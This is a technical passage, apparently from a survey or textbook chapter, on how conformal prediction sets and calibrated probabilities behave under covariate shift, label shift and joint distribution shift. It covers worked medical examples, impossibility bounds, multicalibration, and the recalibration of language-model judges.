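When B's errors are between 0 and 4, coverage drops by 0.2 × (1 − 1) + 0.8 × (0.875 − 0.4375) = 0.35, from 90% to 55%.

A change in the input-output relation can raise coverage as well as lower it. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give the example of outputs that become more or less variable over time for the same inputs. Coverage falls if the variability grows and rises if it shrinks, and they point out that a user can't predict which will happen without further assumptions.

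A change for the better can also lower coverage. Suppose the hospital's model returns the set {intensive care} for its sickest patients and {no intensive care} for the healthiest. After the hospital adopts the better drug, fewer patients in both groups need intensive care, so coverage falls among the sickest and rises among the healthiest. The overall effect depends on how many patients are in each group.

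Some changes in the relation have no effect on coverage. If a model used to predict half a unit too low and now predicts half a unit too high, the absolute errors are the same as before. Errors may also grow or shrink without crossing the threshold. Coverage can also fall for one group of patients and rise for another, so that the overall figure stays at 90% even though the first group is covered less often.

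Barber and colleagues ran simulations that isolate the effect of a change in the input-output relation. They generated 2,000 cases, each with four inputs and an answer equal to a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The distribution of the inputs stayed the same throughout. At each step they refitted a linear regression to all earlier cases and formed a 90% interval for the next one, using a version of conformal prediction that doesn't hold out a calibration sample. When the linear function never changed, coverage was 90.0%. When it changed abruptly twice, average coverage fell to 83.5%, and when it changed gradually, to 83.8%. The density ratio was always 1, so weighting by it would not have changed any interval.

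### When reweighting makes coverage worse

Without weights, coverage at the old threshold q changes for two reasons. The new inputs change it by the covariance of w(X) and c(X), where c(x) = F_P(q | x) is the old coverage at x. The new relation then lowers it by the average of F_P(q | x) − F_Q(q | x) over target inputs. In the shift to 80% B with errors between 0 and 4, the change in inputs lowers coverage by 30 points and the change in the relation lowers it by another 20, leaving 40%.

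Reweighting removes only the loss of coverage caused by the change in inputs. It also moves the threshold to 1.75, where the new input-output relation lowers coverage by 35 points instead of 20, so reweighting raises coverage by 15 points, to 55%.

Correcting for the change in inputs can reduce coverage when the two changes affect it in opposite ways. Suppose every target input belongs to group A, where errors now lie between 0 and 1.1 instead of 0 and 1. The old threshold of 1 covers 1/1.1 of cases, or 91%. The new inputs are easier than the old mix, which makes up for the slightly larger errors. Reweighting gives cases from group B a weight of zero and lowers the threshold to 0.9, the right value for the old errors in A. Coverage then falls to 0.9/1.1, or 82%, even though the weights match the true density ratio.

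Xu and colleagues split the effect of a joint shift in a similar way. They measure the gap between source and target scores by the Wasserstein distance, which for scores is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. This distance is at most the sum of a part due to the change in the inputs and a part due to the change in the relation. They show that density-ratio weights remove the first part but not the second, even when both the inputs and the relation change. But the sum is only an upper bound, so removing one part doesn't always improve coverage, as the example with group A shows.

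A user with target labels can investigate why coverage was lost by checking whether reweighting restores it. If it does, the change in inputs was probably the cause. If it doesn't, either the relation has changed or the source lacks the relevant inputs. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics* (2026), a study of models for automated laboratories that work with tiny volumes of fluid, includes a test of this kind. The test plan predicts that weighted intervals will stay below 80% coverage in most trials on an entirely new chemistry. The test counts infinite intervals separately because they always contain the answer, so they can raise coverage without providing any information.

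### A bound on the loss

The loss in coverage can't exceed the total variation distance between the target's score distribution and the one it would have had under the old relation. This distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, including the event that the score is at or below t. With B's errors between 0 and 4, the distance is 0.4, so the loss can be at most 40 percentage points, and the actual loss is 35.

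Barber and colleagues prove a much more general bound, which needs no assumption about how the cases are distributed or how they depend on one another. Before seeing the data, the user gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, with a larger weight for cases expected to resemble the new one. The new case gets a weight of 1. Let aᵢ be the weight of case i divided by the sum of all n+1 weights. The user then finds a weighted threshold in the usual way, and

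coverage ≥ 1−α − (a₁d₁ + … + aₙdₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the list of all n+1 scores and the same list after case i and the new case swap places. If no two scores are equal, coverage also stays below 1−α plus the same sum plus the new case's share of the weight. So a mild shift can cause only mild overcoverage or undercoverage, as long as the new case's share is small.

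The proof swaps case i with the new case, which changes the probability of coverage by at most dᵢ. After the swap, the new case's place holds the score of case i, and the set covers this score whenever it is at or below the weighted 1−α quantile of all n+1 scores. By the definition of a quantile, the cases that meet this condition always have at least 1−α of the total weight. Averaging over all possible swaps, with case i counted in proportion to aᵢ, shows that the probability of coverage is at least 1−α minus the weighted sum of the distances.

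If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full coverage guarantee holds for any fixed weights the user chose. Weights based on a density ratio don't have this protection, because a wrong ratio can lower coverage even when nothing has shifted. But fixed weights can't adapt to the inputs, and they don't restore exact coverage under a covariate shift.

For a single shift between one source and one target, the theorem's bound is looser than necessary. Let d be the total variation distance between the source and target scores. If the cases are independent, each dᵢ can be as large as 2d − d². In the example without reweighting, d is 0.5, so the theorem bounds the loss of coverage at about 75 points. Comparing the two score distributions directly gives a bound of 50 points, which is exactly the fall from 90% to 40%. The theorem is more useful when each case in a sequence may come from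 a slightly different distribution. In their simulations, Barber and colleagues multiplied a case's weight by 0.99 for every step into the past. Coverage rose from 83.5% to 88.4% with abrupt changes and from 83.8% to 88.8% with gradual drift. This worked because the recent cases had labels, which gave information about the new relation.

The bound depends on scores, not whole cases, which makes it much tighter when the data have many dimensions. A shift in features that the model ignores may make old and new cases look completely different without changing the errors. But total variation does not depend on where two score distributions differ, as Xu and colleagues point out. If group A's errors shrank from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and 0.5, the total variation distance for the group would be 0.5, yet a threshold of 1.75 would cover every case in the group before and after the change.

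A user without target labels can't compute any of these distances. Barber and colleagues say the bound helps only those with prior reason to think the weighted distances are small. They add that if the new case comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the old data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### The price of a guarantee without assumptions

A simple argument shows how large prediction sets must be if the user allows for every possible change in the relation. Suppose there are K possible labels. A label-free rule receives labelled source cases and any number of unlabelled target inputs, and it may use random numbers. For each new target input X, it returns a set C(X). The user wants at least 1−α coverage on the target, whatever Q(Y | X) is.

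Pick any label y, and consider a target in which y is the true answer for every input. The source data and the target inputs have the same distribution as under any other relation, so the rule returns its sets with the same probabilities too. In this target, a set contains the true answer exactly when it contains y. Coverage therefore requires

P(y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α.

The same argument works for each of the K labels. The mean size of the set is the sum of these K probabilities, so

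mean size ≥ K(1−α).

With ten labels and a target of 90%, the sets must contain nine labels on average. A user can get the same coverage and average size without any data or model by returning all ten labels with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise.

The rule's sets are this large on every target with these inputs, even one where the relation hasn't changed and the model is almost always right.

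Guaranteeing coverage still requires large sets even if the user rules out implausible worlds, such as one in which every photograph shows a cat. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves a similar result with a target in which all K labels are equally likely, whatever the input. Coverage on that target is the mean set size divided by K, so 90% coverage again requires a mean size of at least 0.9K. To get smaller sets, the user has to assume something that excludes this relation as well.

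For numerical answers on a scale of length L, the same reasoning shows that the prediction set's mean length is at least (1−α)L. If the answers have no upper or lower limit, the mean length is infinite.

Requiring coverage at every single input leads to a limit of the same form, even without a shift. When the answer space is finite in size, *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that the mean size of the set at a given input must be at least 1−α times the size of the whole space. The rule that returns everything or nothing at random again achieves this minimum. In that problem, the user lacks labelled cases at one exact input, whereas after an unrestricted change in the relation, the user lacks relevant labelled cases at every input. Sorting the inputs into a few groups solves the first problem but not the second, since the K(1−α) argument holds even if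 all inputs are identical.

The user also cannot measure how much coverage has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are not always enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the target. If the classifier can be any function of the inputs, they are enough only when assumptions about the shift, together with these data, leave a single possible Q(Y | X), so no one method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Coverage has the same problem because it is the accuracy of the claim that the set contains the answer. In the table for group B, identical data are compatible with coverage of 34%, 55%, 90% and 100%.

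### Coverage within each class

The K(1−α) bound assumes that the user wants protection against every relation. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for coverage within each class, two possible relations can be enough to make label-free sets larger than necessary.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of skin, and one of the classes is a particular disease. In some target photographs the skin looks typical of the disease, so the score for "disease" is low. In another 20% of photographs it looks atypical, and the score for "disease" is much higher. Two accounts fit the same photographs:

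- The disease always looks typical and appears in 5% of photographs. The atypical photographs all show something else.
- The same 5% show the disease, but a new strain has also appeared, and every atypical photograph shows the disease too.

Under the first account, a low threshold for "disease" is enough. Under the second, the disease appears in 25% of photographs, and four in five cases look atypical. A low threshold would miss all the atypical cases, so the threshold has to be much higher.

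A label-free rule receives the same data under both accounts, so it must treat them alike. To reach 90% coverage of the disease under the second account, it needs at least 70 percentage points from the atypical cases, because the typical ones can contribute at most 20. It must therefore include "disease" in at least 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, of the sets for atypical photographs. If the first account is true, all these inclusions are wrong, and they add 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175 labels to the average set.

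In general, let m be the share of target inputs that look atypical, and let θ be the share of the class that these inputs make up under the second account. If θ is greater than α, any label-free rule that covers every class under both accounts has a mean size under the first account of at least

best possible mean size + m(θ − α)/θ.

The best possible set size here is that of a rule designed for the first account alone. This holds for any method of forming sets, including randomised methods, not only for rules with one threshold per class. More unlabelled photographs would improve the estimate of m but wouldn't help the user choose between the accounts.

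An extra 0.175 labels is small compared with nine labels out of ten. But here the user has already excluded all but two relations, and neither is far-fetched. Labels for some of the atypical photographs would show which relation holds, and Han and colleagues also work out how many target labels a user needs in general.

### What these results leave possible

None of these limits implies that coverage will fall in a particular deployment. The relation may not have changed, or it may have changed in a way that makes the sets too large. Han and colleagues note that their result concerns unrestricted joint shift, so label-free guarantees remain possible under covariate shift, label shift, a limit on the joint density ratio or any other assumption that links the source to the target. Such an assumption helps by excluding some of the relations that would otherwise fit the data.

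Despite these limits, a label-free method can still work well on many real shifts. Han and colleagues cite methods that adjust scores or thresholds based on the model's uncertainty about the target inputs, and they accept that this can improve prediction sets when the shift has a useful structure. If larger errors usually come with greater uncertainty, it makes sense to widen the sets when uncertainty rises. But the user is then relying on that link, and unlabelled data can't confirm that it still holds.

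Even a rough assumption about how the relation changed can give a useful guarantee. In the formula for lost coverage, inputs for which the relation hasn't changed contribute nothing, and the others contribute at most 1 each, so the loss can't exceed the share of target inputs for which the relation has changed. Suppose a hospital knows that a new drug could affect at most 5% of its patients, but not how. If it also knows the density ratio, it can aim for 95% coverage with weighted conformal prediction and be sure of at least 90%.

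## What happens to calibrated probabilities under each shift

Suppose a model gives every patient a 50% chance of having a disease. The patients fall into two equally common groups, and the disease rate is 40% in the first and 60% in the second. The forecast is calibrated because half of the patients who receive it have the disease.

If the second group grows to 80% of patients, the share with the disease becomes

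0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56,

so the forecast is now six points too low. Separate forecasts of 40% and 60% would survive this change and any other change of mix, since each goes to only one group. But if the rate in the second group also rises to 90%, the forecast of 60% is 30 points too low.

There is a formula for the effect of a covariate shift, much like the one for coverage. Let η(x) be the chance that a case with input x is positive. Among source cases that receive the forecast p, η averages p. On the target, these cases count in proportion to w(x), so

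true rate on the target = p + covariance of w(X) and η(X) / average of w(X),

with the covariance and the average taken over source cases that receive p. In the example, the density ratios are 0.4 and 1.6, the covariance is 0.06 and the average ratio is 1, which gives 56%. The covariance is always zero if everyone with the same forecast has the same true chance. A model that has learned P(Y | X) exactly therefore stays calibrated under every covariate shift, as Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, point out.

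They also show how badly calibrated an imperfect model can be when only the inputs change. They trained a small neural network on artificial data, then recalibrated it on labelled source cases. Of the source cases with forecasts between 70% and 80%, 70–80% were positive. On a target with the same P(Y | X) but different inputs, nearly all the cases in that band were positive.

### Reweighted bins

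Many users recalibrate a model by passing its scores through a smooth, increasing curve. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each forecast by a constant, and Platt scaling multiplies them by one constant and adds another. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proves that no method of this kind can guarantee calibration for every model and distribution, even with unlimited data.

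Such a curve never maps two different scores to the same value. If scores vary continuously, a new case almost never has the same score as a calibration case, so we can't tell from the data whether half the cases at every score are positive or each score has its own fixed answer, 0 or 1. At 90% confidence, no guarantee can limit the error to less than 20 percentage points.

Binning avoids this problem. The user sorts the scores into bins and replaces each forecast with the share of positives among the calibration cases in its bin. With ten bins of 1,000 calibration cases each, Gupta and colleagues' bound implies that, with probability at least 90%, all ten forecasts are within about seven percentage points of their bins' true rates.

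For a covariate shift, they replace the share of positives in each bin with a weighted share,

Σ w(Xᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ w(Xᵢ).

In the example, this changes the forecast from 50% to the correct 56%. The guarantee requires that the user knows w and that it lies between two positive numbers, L and U, at every input. If the bins hold roughly equal numbers of source cases, then with probability at least 1−α every bin's error is at most

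c × (U/L)² × √(B ln(6B/α) / 2n),

provided that n is at least c(U/L)²B ln²(6B/α). Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on the distribution.

The bound grows quickly with the range of the ratio. In the example U/L is 1.6/0.4 = 4, so the bound is 16 times as wide as it would be with equal weights, and making up for this would take 256 times as many cases. The actual loss of precision is far smaller, since the effective sample size is still about 74% of n. Requiring L to be positive is also stricter than anything in weighted conformal prediction, because it rules out a target that lacks some of the source's inputs, even though the user could give those cases a weight of zero.

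If the user has to estimate w, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the estimate's largest error across all inputs shrinks to zero. Gupta and colleagues regard the problem as hopeless when w is unknown and can take any form.

Weights can also improve temperature scaling, although without the same guarantee. The user picks the constant that minimises the weighted loss on source cases, which under a covariate shift is also the one that works best on the target. Pampari and Ermon tried this on a classifier trained on one collection of handwritten digits and tested on another. Ordinary temperature scaling left it poorly calibrated, but the weighted version calibrated it almost as well as temperature scaling with target labels would have.

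Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, prove an upper bound on any forecaster's calibration error on the target distribution, and choose the temperature that minimises this bound. The bound includes the classifier's whole squared error, so it stays well above zero when outcomes are hard to predict, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. It is useful for choosing a temperature, but usually too loose to certify that the resulting forecasts are well calibrated.

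### When the relation changes too

When the second group's rate is 90%, the weighted share is still 56%, because the weights and the source answers haven't changed. The true rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 80%, so reweighting reduces the error from 30 points to 24.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no label-free method can rule out large errors of this kind. It considers two targets in which every case has the same input, but 25% of cases are positive in one and 75% in the other. The unlabelled data are identical, so the method gives the same forecast for both and must be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them.

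If the input-output relation can change in any way, no model can guarantee an average error below 50 percentage points. Let m be the average forecast on the target data. The average error is 1−m if every case is positive and m if every case is negative, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. Forecasting 50% for every case keeps the average error to at most 50 points, so in the worst case a model is no help, just as with prediction sets.

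### Multicalibration

Separate forecasts for each group stay calibrated when the mix of groups changes because they are calibrated within each group. Multicalibration extends this within-group calibration to a large family of groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to protect groups of people from biased predictions.

Let H be a family of functions of the input. A forecast f is multicalibrated for H if, for every h in H and every value v that f takes,

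average of h(X) × (Y − v) = 0 among cases with f(X) = v.

If h is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, this is ordinary calibration among smokers. But h can be any weighting of the inputs, including the density ratio w. If the equation holds for h = w, the weighted share of positives among cases with forecast v is v. Under a covariate shift, that weighted share is the true rate on the target, so the forecast is still calibrated there.

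A family doesn't have to include every density ratio, because a condition that holds for two functions also holds for any weighted sum of them. In the example, the density ratio for any change of mix is a constant a on the first group and a constant b on the second, so the two group indicators are enough. Gibbs and colleagues used the same idea to maintain coverage under a family of input shifts.

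The usual algorithm, MCBoost, starts from any model and fits a simple regression to the model's errors on labelled source data. If the regression finds a pattern, the algorithm corrects the forecasts for it and repeats the search. It stops when the remaining patterns are smaller than a chosen tolerance. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) shows that the final forecasts are calibrated, to within a multiple of the tolerance, for sums of the functions the regressions can produce. If the regressions are small decision trees, these sums can be much more complicated than any single tree.

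Accuracy alone doesn't provide this protection. In a simulation by Ye and Li, random forests often had smaller overall errors than a linear model but larger average biases within groups. A model that gave the true probability for every case would satisfy all the conditions of multicalibration at once, but with limited data, using many small groups adds noise. Ye and Li found that more groups and finer bands of forecasts improved calibration but could slightly increase overall error. Stopping the algorithm early helped limit that increase.

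### Universal adaptability

A multicalibrated model can be built without data from the target population. One hospital could publish such a model, and others could apply it to their own patients without estimating a density ratio. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for the simpler task of estimating the average outcome in a new population by averaging the model's forecasts over its members.

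This task needs only a weaker condition, known as multiaccuracy. For every function c in the family, the average of c(X) × (Y − f(X)) over all source cases must be at most α in size, with no separate condition for each forecast value. Under a covariate shift, the error on the target is the average of w(X) × (Y − f(X)) over the source. Replacing w with the closest function c in the family changes this by at most the average of |w(X) − c(X)|, because Y − f(X) is never larger than 1 in size. Therefore

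error in the average outcome ≤ α + average of |w(X) − c(X)|.

Kim and colleagues state the result relative to propensity weighting, the standard method, which estimates a new density ratio for each target. They call a model universally adaptable if its error is not much larger than that of propensity weighting on any target.

The test used two American health surveys linked to death records. The source had 20,050 adults, of whom 27.7% died within 15 years, and the target had 19,738, of whom 17.6% did. The table gives the size of the error in the estimated death rate, in percentage points.

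| Target group | Source average | Propensity weighting | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| White | 18.55 | 3.53 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 4.14 | 4.00 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Aged 18–24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

This is better evidence than an artificial shift within one dataset, because the relation between inputs and deaths could have differed between the two surveys. The multicalibrated forest did well overall but not in every group. Among the youngest adults, its error was 1.76 percentage points, while the true rate was only 2.23%.

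A second experiment shows how much the error depends on the family of functions. Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout after artificial shifts of increasing strength. A version of multicalibration based on decision trees had small errors when a tree also generated the shift, but considerable errors when a logistic formula did. Ye and Li's more general theorem also includes a term for the distance between the density ratio and the family. *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) extends the approach to prediction and uncertainty estimates on unseen targets, but it also assumes that the relation between X and Y stays fixed. If that relation changes and the second group's rate rises to 90%, calibration on every group of source inputs doesn't correct the forecast of 60%.

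### Groups that depend on inputs and outcomes

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, let the functions depend on the answer as well as the input. The condition becomes

average of h(X, Y) × (Y − v) = 0 among cases with f(X) = v.

If h is the whole-case ratio r(x, y), this makes f calibrated on the target even when P(Y | X) has changed. Wu and colleagues prove that when the family contains the ratio for every target of interest and the condition holds approximately, adjusting the forecasts can reduce the squared error on any of these targets by at most a small amount.

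Suppose two hospitals each have equal numbers of patients in two groups. In the first hospital the disease rates are 40% and 60%, and in the second they are 60% and 40%. If the first hospital supplies three quarters of the labelled data, the pooled rates are 45% and 55%. Forecasts of 45% and 55% are calibrated on the pooled data but wrong in both hospitals. A forecast of 50% for everyone is calibrated in both hospitals, and in any third hospital whose patients are a mixture of the first two populations in any proportion. However, this forecast no longer distinguishes between the groups. Wu and colleagues describe this as a balance between accuracy and invariance.

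This approach covers any joint shift whose ratio is a weighted sum of functions in the family. But a larger family leaves fewer forecasts that satisfy all the conditions, and there may be none. For example, no forecast based on group alone is calibrated on both the original patients, with rates of 40% and 60%, and the target in which the second group makes up 80% of patients and has a rate of 90%. A single forecast for everyone would have to be 50% for the original patients and 80% for the target. Separate forecasts for each group fail as well, because the second group's forecast would have to be 60% for the original patients and 90% for the target.

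The user also needs labelled data that show how the relation varies. In the main version, these data come from several environments, such as hospitals, and each case is marked with its environment. A classifier estimates the ratios by predicting the environment from the input and the answer together. The final target needs no labels if its joint distribution is a weighted sum of those already seen, but the user can't confirm this from unlabelled target inputs. Wu and colleagues also offer a version for a single environment, which assumes that the target contains more of the cases on which an earlier model made large errors. This version needs only source labels, but its guarantee depends on a guess about the shift.

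The algorithm was tested on data with real differences between environments. When predicting personal income in occupations absent from training, it had an error of 0.428, compared with 0.487 for ordinary training and 0.332 for a model trained on the target data. For poverty estimates from satellite images, the correlation with true values in urban or rural areas, whichever was lower, rose only from 0.48 to 0.50, well within the margin of error. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration.

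### Recalibrating language-model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another. In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab published a study of whether a correction to a judge's probabilities on one type of task still works on another. They used 13 judges and eight types of task, including mathematics, code, summaries and yes/no questions, with 40 items of each type. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer written by one of two small language models, and gave a probability that the candidate answer was correct.

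Afrin and Shihab ran 1,176 transfers, each consisting of one judge, one source task and one target task. The total includes a repeat with the second model's answers. In each transfer, they fitted the corrections to 24 labelled source items and tested them on 24 target items. They set aside another 16 labelled target items for methods that use target labels.

The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. In the main set of 448 transfers, the raw judges scored 0.414 on average, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% for every answer. The table shows how each correction changed the score and how often it made the score worse.

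| Correction | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, source labels | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, source labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, reweighted source labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Correction that assumes label shift | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |

Reweighting made no difference to the average result of Platt scaling. One possible cause is that the relation between inputs and correct answers differs across tasks, which weights can't correct for. Afrin and Shihab list three others: the source may lack the target's inputs, the estimated density ratio may be wrong, or the sample may be too small.

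To separate these explanations, they built artificial shifts of known types from the judges' real scores. In a covariate shift designed so that weights should matter, plain Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.324. Estimated weights reduced this to 0.256, close to the 0.257 for the true weights, so the method worked. In a pure concept shift, all three scores were about 0.31.

On the real tasks, the plain and weighted versions both scored 0.362. The classifier that estimated the density ratio used the words and word pairs in each question, and in the median transfer it separated source questions from target questions perfectly. By that measure, the tasks barely overlapped. After Afrin and Shihab capped and rescaled the weights, the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which means the weights were nearly equal. The matching scores resemble the result for concept shift, but nearly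 equal weights could also explain them.

The high figure here meant that the weights were nearly equal, not that the shift was mild, as it usually would. The weighted fit was therefore almost the same as the unweighted one, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the relation changed. Afrin and Shihab attribute the failure to the lack of overlap, at least in this representation of the questions.

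The results differed for judges with better raw probabilities. Four newer open models had an average raw Brier score of 0.299, which Platt scaling with source labels worsened by 0.018. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232, which Platt scaling worsened by 0.052 with source labels and improved by the same amount with 16 target labels. This suggests that a correction from another task does more harm when there is less to correct, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge of its kind. Individual transfers are also noisy, with 40 items per task.

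Afrin and Shihab also asked whether a change in the share of correct answers between tasks can warn that a correction will fail, and they give an example in which it can't. A judge gives forecasts of 25% and 75% equally often, and both are calibrated on the source. If the true rates swap on the target, half the answers are still correct, but every forecast is off by 50 percentage points. In the main experiment, the correlation between the gap in accuracy and the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second model's answers, it was 0.09.

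## Joint shifts that unlabelled data can still correct

Target inputs alone don't show how the input-output relation has changed, but sometimes the user knows what form the change takes. Label shift is the main case. When flu rose from 20% to 50% of patients in the earlier example, P(Y | X) changed, but half of flu patients and a tenth of cold patients still had a fever. The user can work out the new relation from these two rates and the target inputs, without any new diagnoses.

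The assumption that P(X | Y) stays fixed is most natural when the answer causes the input. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give the example of diseases, which cause symptoms.

### Estimating the new label frequencies

Suppose a classifier predicts flu for every patient with a fever and a cold for everyone else. If a share π of the new patients have flu, the share for whom it predicts flu is

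0.5π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.4π.

The classifier predicts flu for 30% of the new patients, so π = 0.5. Counting its predictions would give only 30%, because it misses half of all flu cases.

With more classes, the user needs the classifier's confusion matrix, C. The entry in row i and column j is the share of source cases for which the classifier predicts i and the true label is j. Here it is:

| | Flu | Cold |
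|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts flu | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Classifier predicts cold | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Let w(y) be the frequency of label y in the target divided by its frequency in the source. If flu becomes w(flu) times as common and flu patients look the same as before, every entry in the flu column grows by that factor. The rows must then add up to the shares of each prediction on the target:

0.10 × w(flu) + 0.08 × w(cold) = 0.30

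0.10 × w(flu) + 0.72 × w(cold) = 0.70

The solution is w(flu) = 2.5 and w(cold) = 0.625, so flu makes up 0.2 × 2.5 = 50% of the new patients. In matrix form, q = Cw, so w = C⁻¹q, where q lists the share of each prediction. Podkopaev and Ramdas credit this method to Lipton and colleagues.

The method works only if every target class occurs in the source. If the source patients had only colds and flu and Covid-19 then arrives, fevers caused by Covid-19 are counted as flu. The matrix must also be invertible. If fever were equally common in both diseases, the share of feverish patients would carry no information about π. A weak classifier is enough in principle, but it magnifies errors. In this example, an error of one percentage point in the share of feverish patients becomes an error of 2.5 points in π.

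The impossibility result does not apply under label shift, because label shift rules out the targets used in the proof. In one of those targets, every patient has flu but the inputs have the same distribution as before. Under label shift, half of the patients would then have a fever, but only 30% do. When the matrix is invertible, only one set of label frequencies fits the classifier's predictions, so only one P(Y | X) is possible.

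Another method averages the classifier's probabilities over the target inputs, treats the averages as the new label frequencies, corrects each probability accordingly and repeats. In the example, the source probabilities of flu are 56% with a fever and 12% without, so the first average is 25%. Later averages approach 50%. Podkopaev and Ramdas report that this method tends to work better in practice if the classifier is first calibrated on source data. But the theory behind the method requires the probabilities for all classes to be jointly calibrated, which is hard to guarantee. *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift* (Jeong, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate calibrated classifier only to estimate the label frequencies in a stream of unlabelled cases.

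These methods can make forecasts worse if P(X | Y) changes. Suppose flu still makes up 20% of cases, but a new strain causes a fever in 90% of flu patients. The share of feverish patients is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, and the equations give π = 40%, twice the true figure. For patients without a fever, the corrected probability of flu is 27%. The true value is 3%, so the original forecast of 12% was closer. The unlabelled data can't reveal this error, because a label shift to 40% flu would produce the same share of fevers. Only a share below 10% or above 50% would contradict label shift. A classifier with more detailed outputs makes such contradictions easier to find, but some changes in P(X | Y) will always look like a label shift.

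### Prediction sets under label shift

Under label shift, P(X | Y) cancels out of the whole-case ratio and leaves r(x, y) = w(y). Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore weight each calibration case by the ratio for its label.

The new case's weight depends on its label, which is unknown. The method therefore computes a separate threshold for each candidate label y, using the weight the new case would have if y were true. With 20 flu patients and 80 cold patients in the calibration sample, their weights add up to 20 × 2.5 + 80 × 0.625 = 100. The new patient's share of the total weight is 2.5/102.5, or 2.4%, if the candidate label is flu, and 0.625/100.625, or 0.6%, if it is a cold.

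If the user knows w, coverage is at least 1−α for any model and sample size. For an estimated w, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove the same bound only in the limit of large samples, under a mild technical condition on the weights.

One test of the method used artificial data with three classes, whose shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Over 1,000 simulations, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its target coverage, while both true and estimated weights restored it. A second test used a neural network to predict the quality ratings of white wines, with about 100 calibration cases. The shares of the three ratings changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. True weights brought coverage close to the target, and estimated weights left it slightly lower.

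Calibrating each class separately requires no weights or target inputs. Under label shift, the scores within each class keep the same distribution, so the coverage guarantee for each class still holds on the target, and therefore holds on average over any mix of classes. The guarantee is exact in finite samples.

A drawback of per-class sets is that each class needs its own calibration cases. In the three-class simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that per-class and weighted sets were similar in size after the shift when there were about 350 calibration cases. With about 100, the per-class sets were larger, and the rarest class had only about ten cases, barely enough for a finite threshold.

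Per-class calibration can fail badly if the appearance of a class changes. In the earlier skin disease example, a new strain made four in five cases look atypical. A threshold that covers 90% of typical cases and no atypical ones would cover only 18% of all cases of the disease (0.2 × 0.9).

### Allowing for error in the weights

A guarantee that holds in the limit doesn't bound the error in weights estimated from a finite sample. With 1,000 new patients, chance alone can move the share with a fever by about three percentage points in either direction. Even if the user knows the confusion matrix exactly, the estimate of π could then range from 43% to 57%, and w(flu) from 2.1 to 2.9.

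Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, include this error in the guarantee. They compute a confidence interval for each entry of C and q, which makes 110 intervals for ten classes. They then solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, using the intervals in place of single numbers. At each step they combine the endpoints that give the lowest and highest possible results, which produces an interval for each weight. An existing method then finds a threshold that is valid if the true weights lie inside their intervals. With probability at least 1−δ over the labelled and unlabelled samples, the resulting sets cover at least 1−α of target cases.

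Si and colleagues tested this on five datasets, with 100 repetitions each and δ = 0.0005. In the chest X-ray dataset, the shift raised one of six conditions from 4.5% to 44.5% of cases. Their method met the guarantee on all five datasets, but a version that treated the estimated weights as exact did not. Only one other method consistently met the guarantee, and it used a cruder bound and usually gave larger prediction sets. The two methods gave sets of similar size when the shift was small, as when one of ten image classes rose from 10% to 18.2%.

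The method needs a lot of data. The experiments used between 26,000 and 67,200 labelled source cases, and the algorithm returns no answer if the intervals become too wide. Like Podkopaev and Ramdas, Si and colleagues created their shifts by resampling, which kept P(X | Y) fixed. The intervals account for sampling error, but not for a change in P(X | Y) such as a new strain could cause.

### Calibrated probabilities under label shift

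The same weights can correct forecasts. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a label is its old probability times w(y), divided by the sum of these products over all labels. For feverish patients, the old probabilities are 10/18 for flu and 8/18 for a cold, so the new probability of flu is

2.5 × 10/18 / (2.5 × 10/18 + 0.625 × 8/18) = 25/30,

or 83%, as in the earlier example. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that users can also retrain the classifier with these weights.

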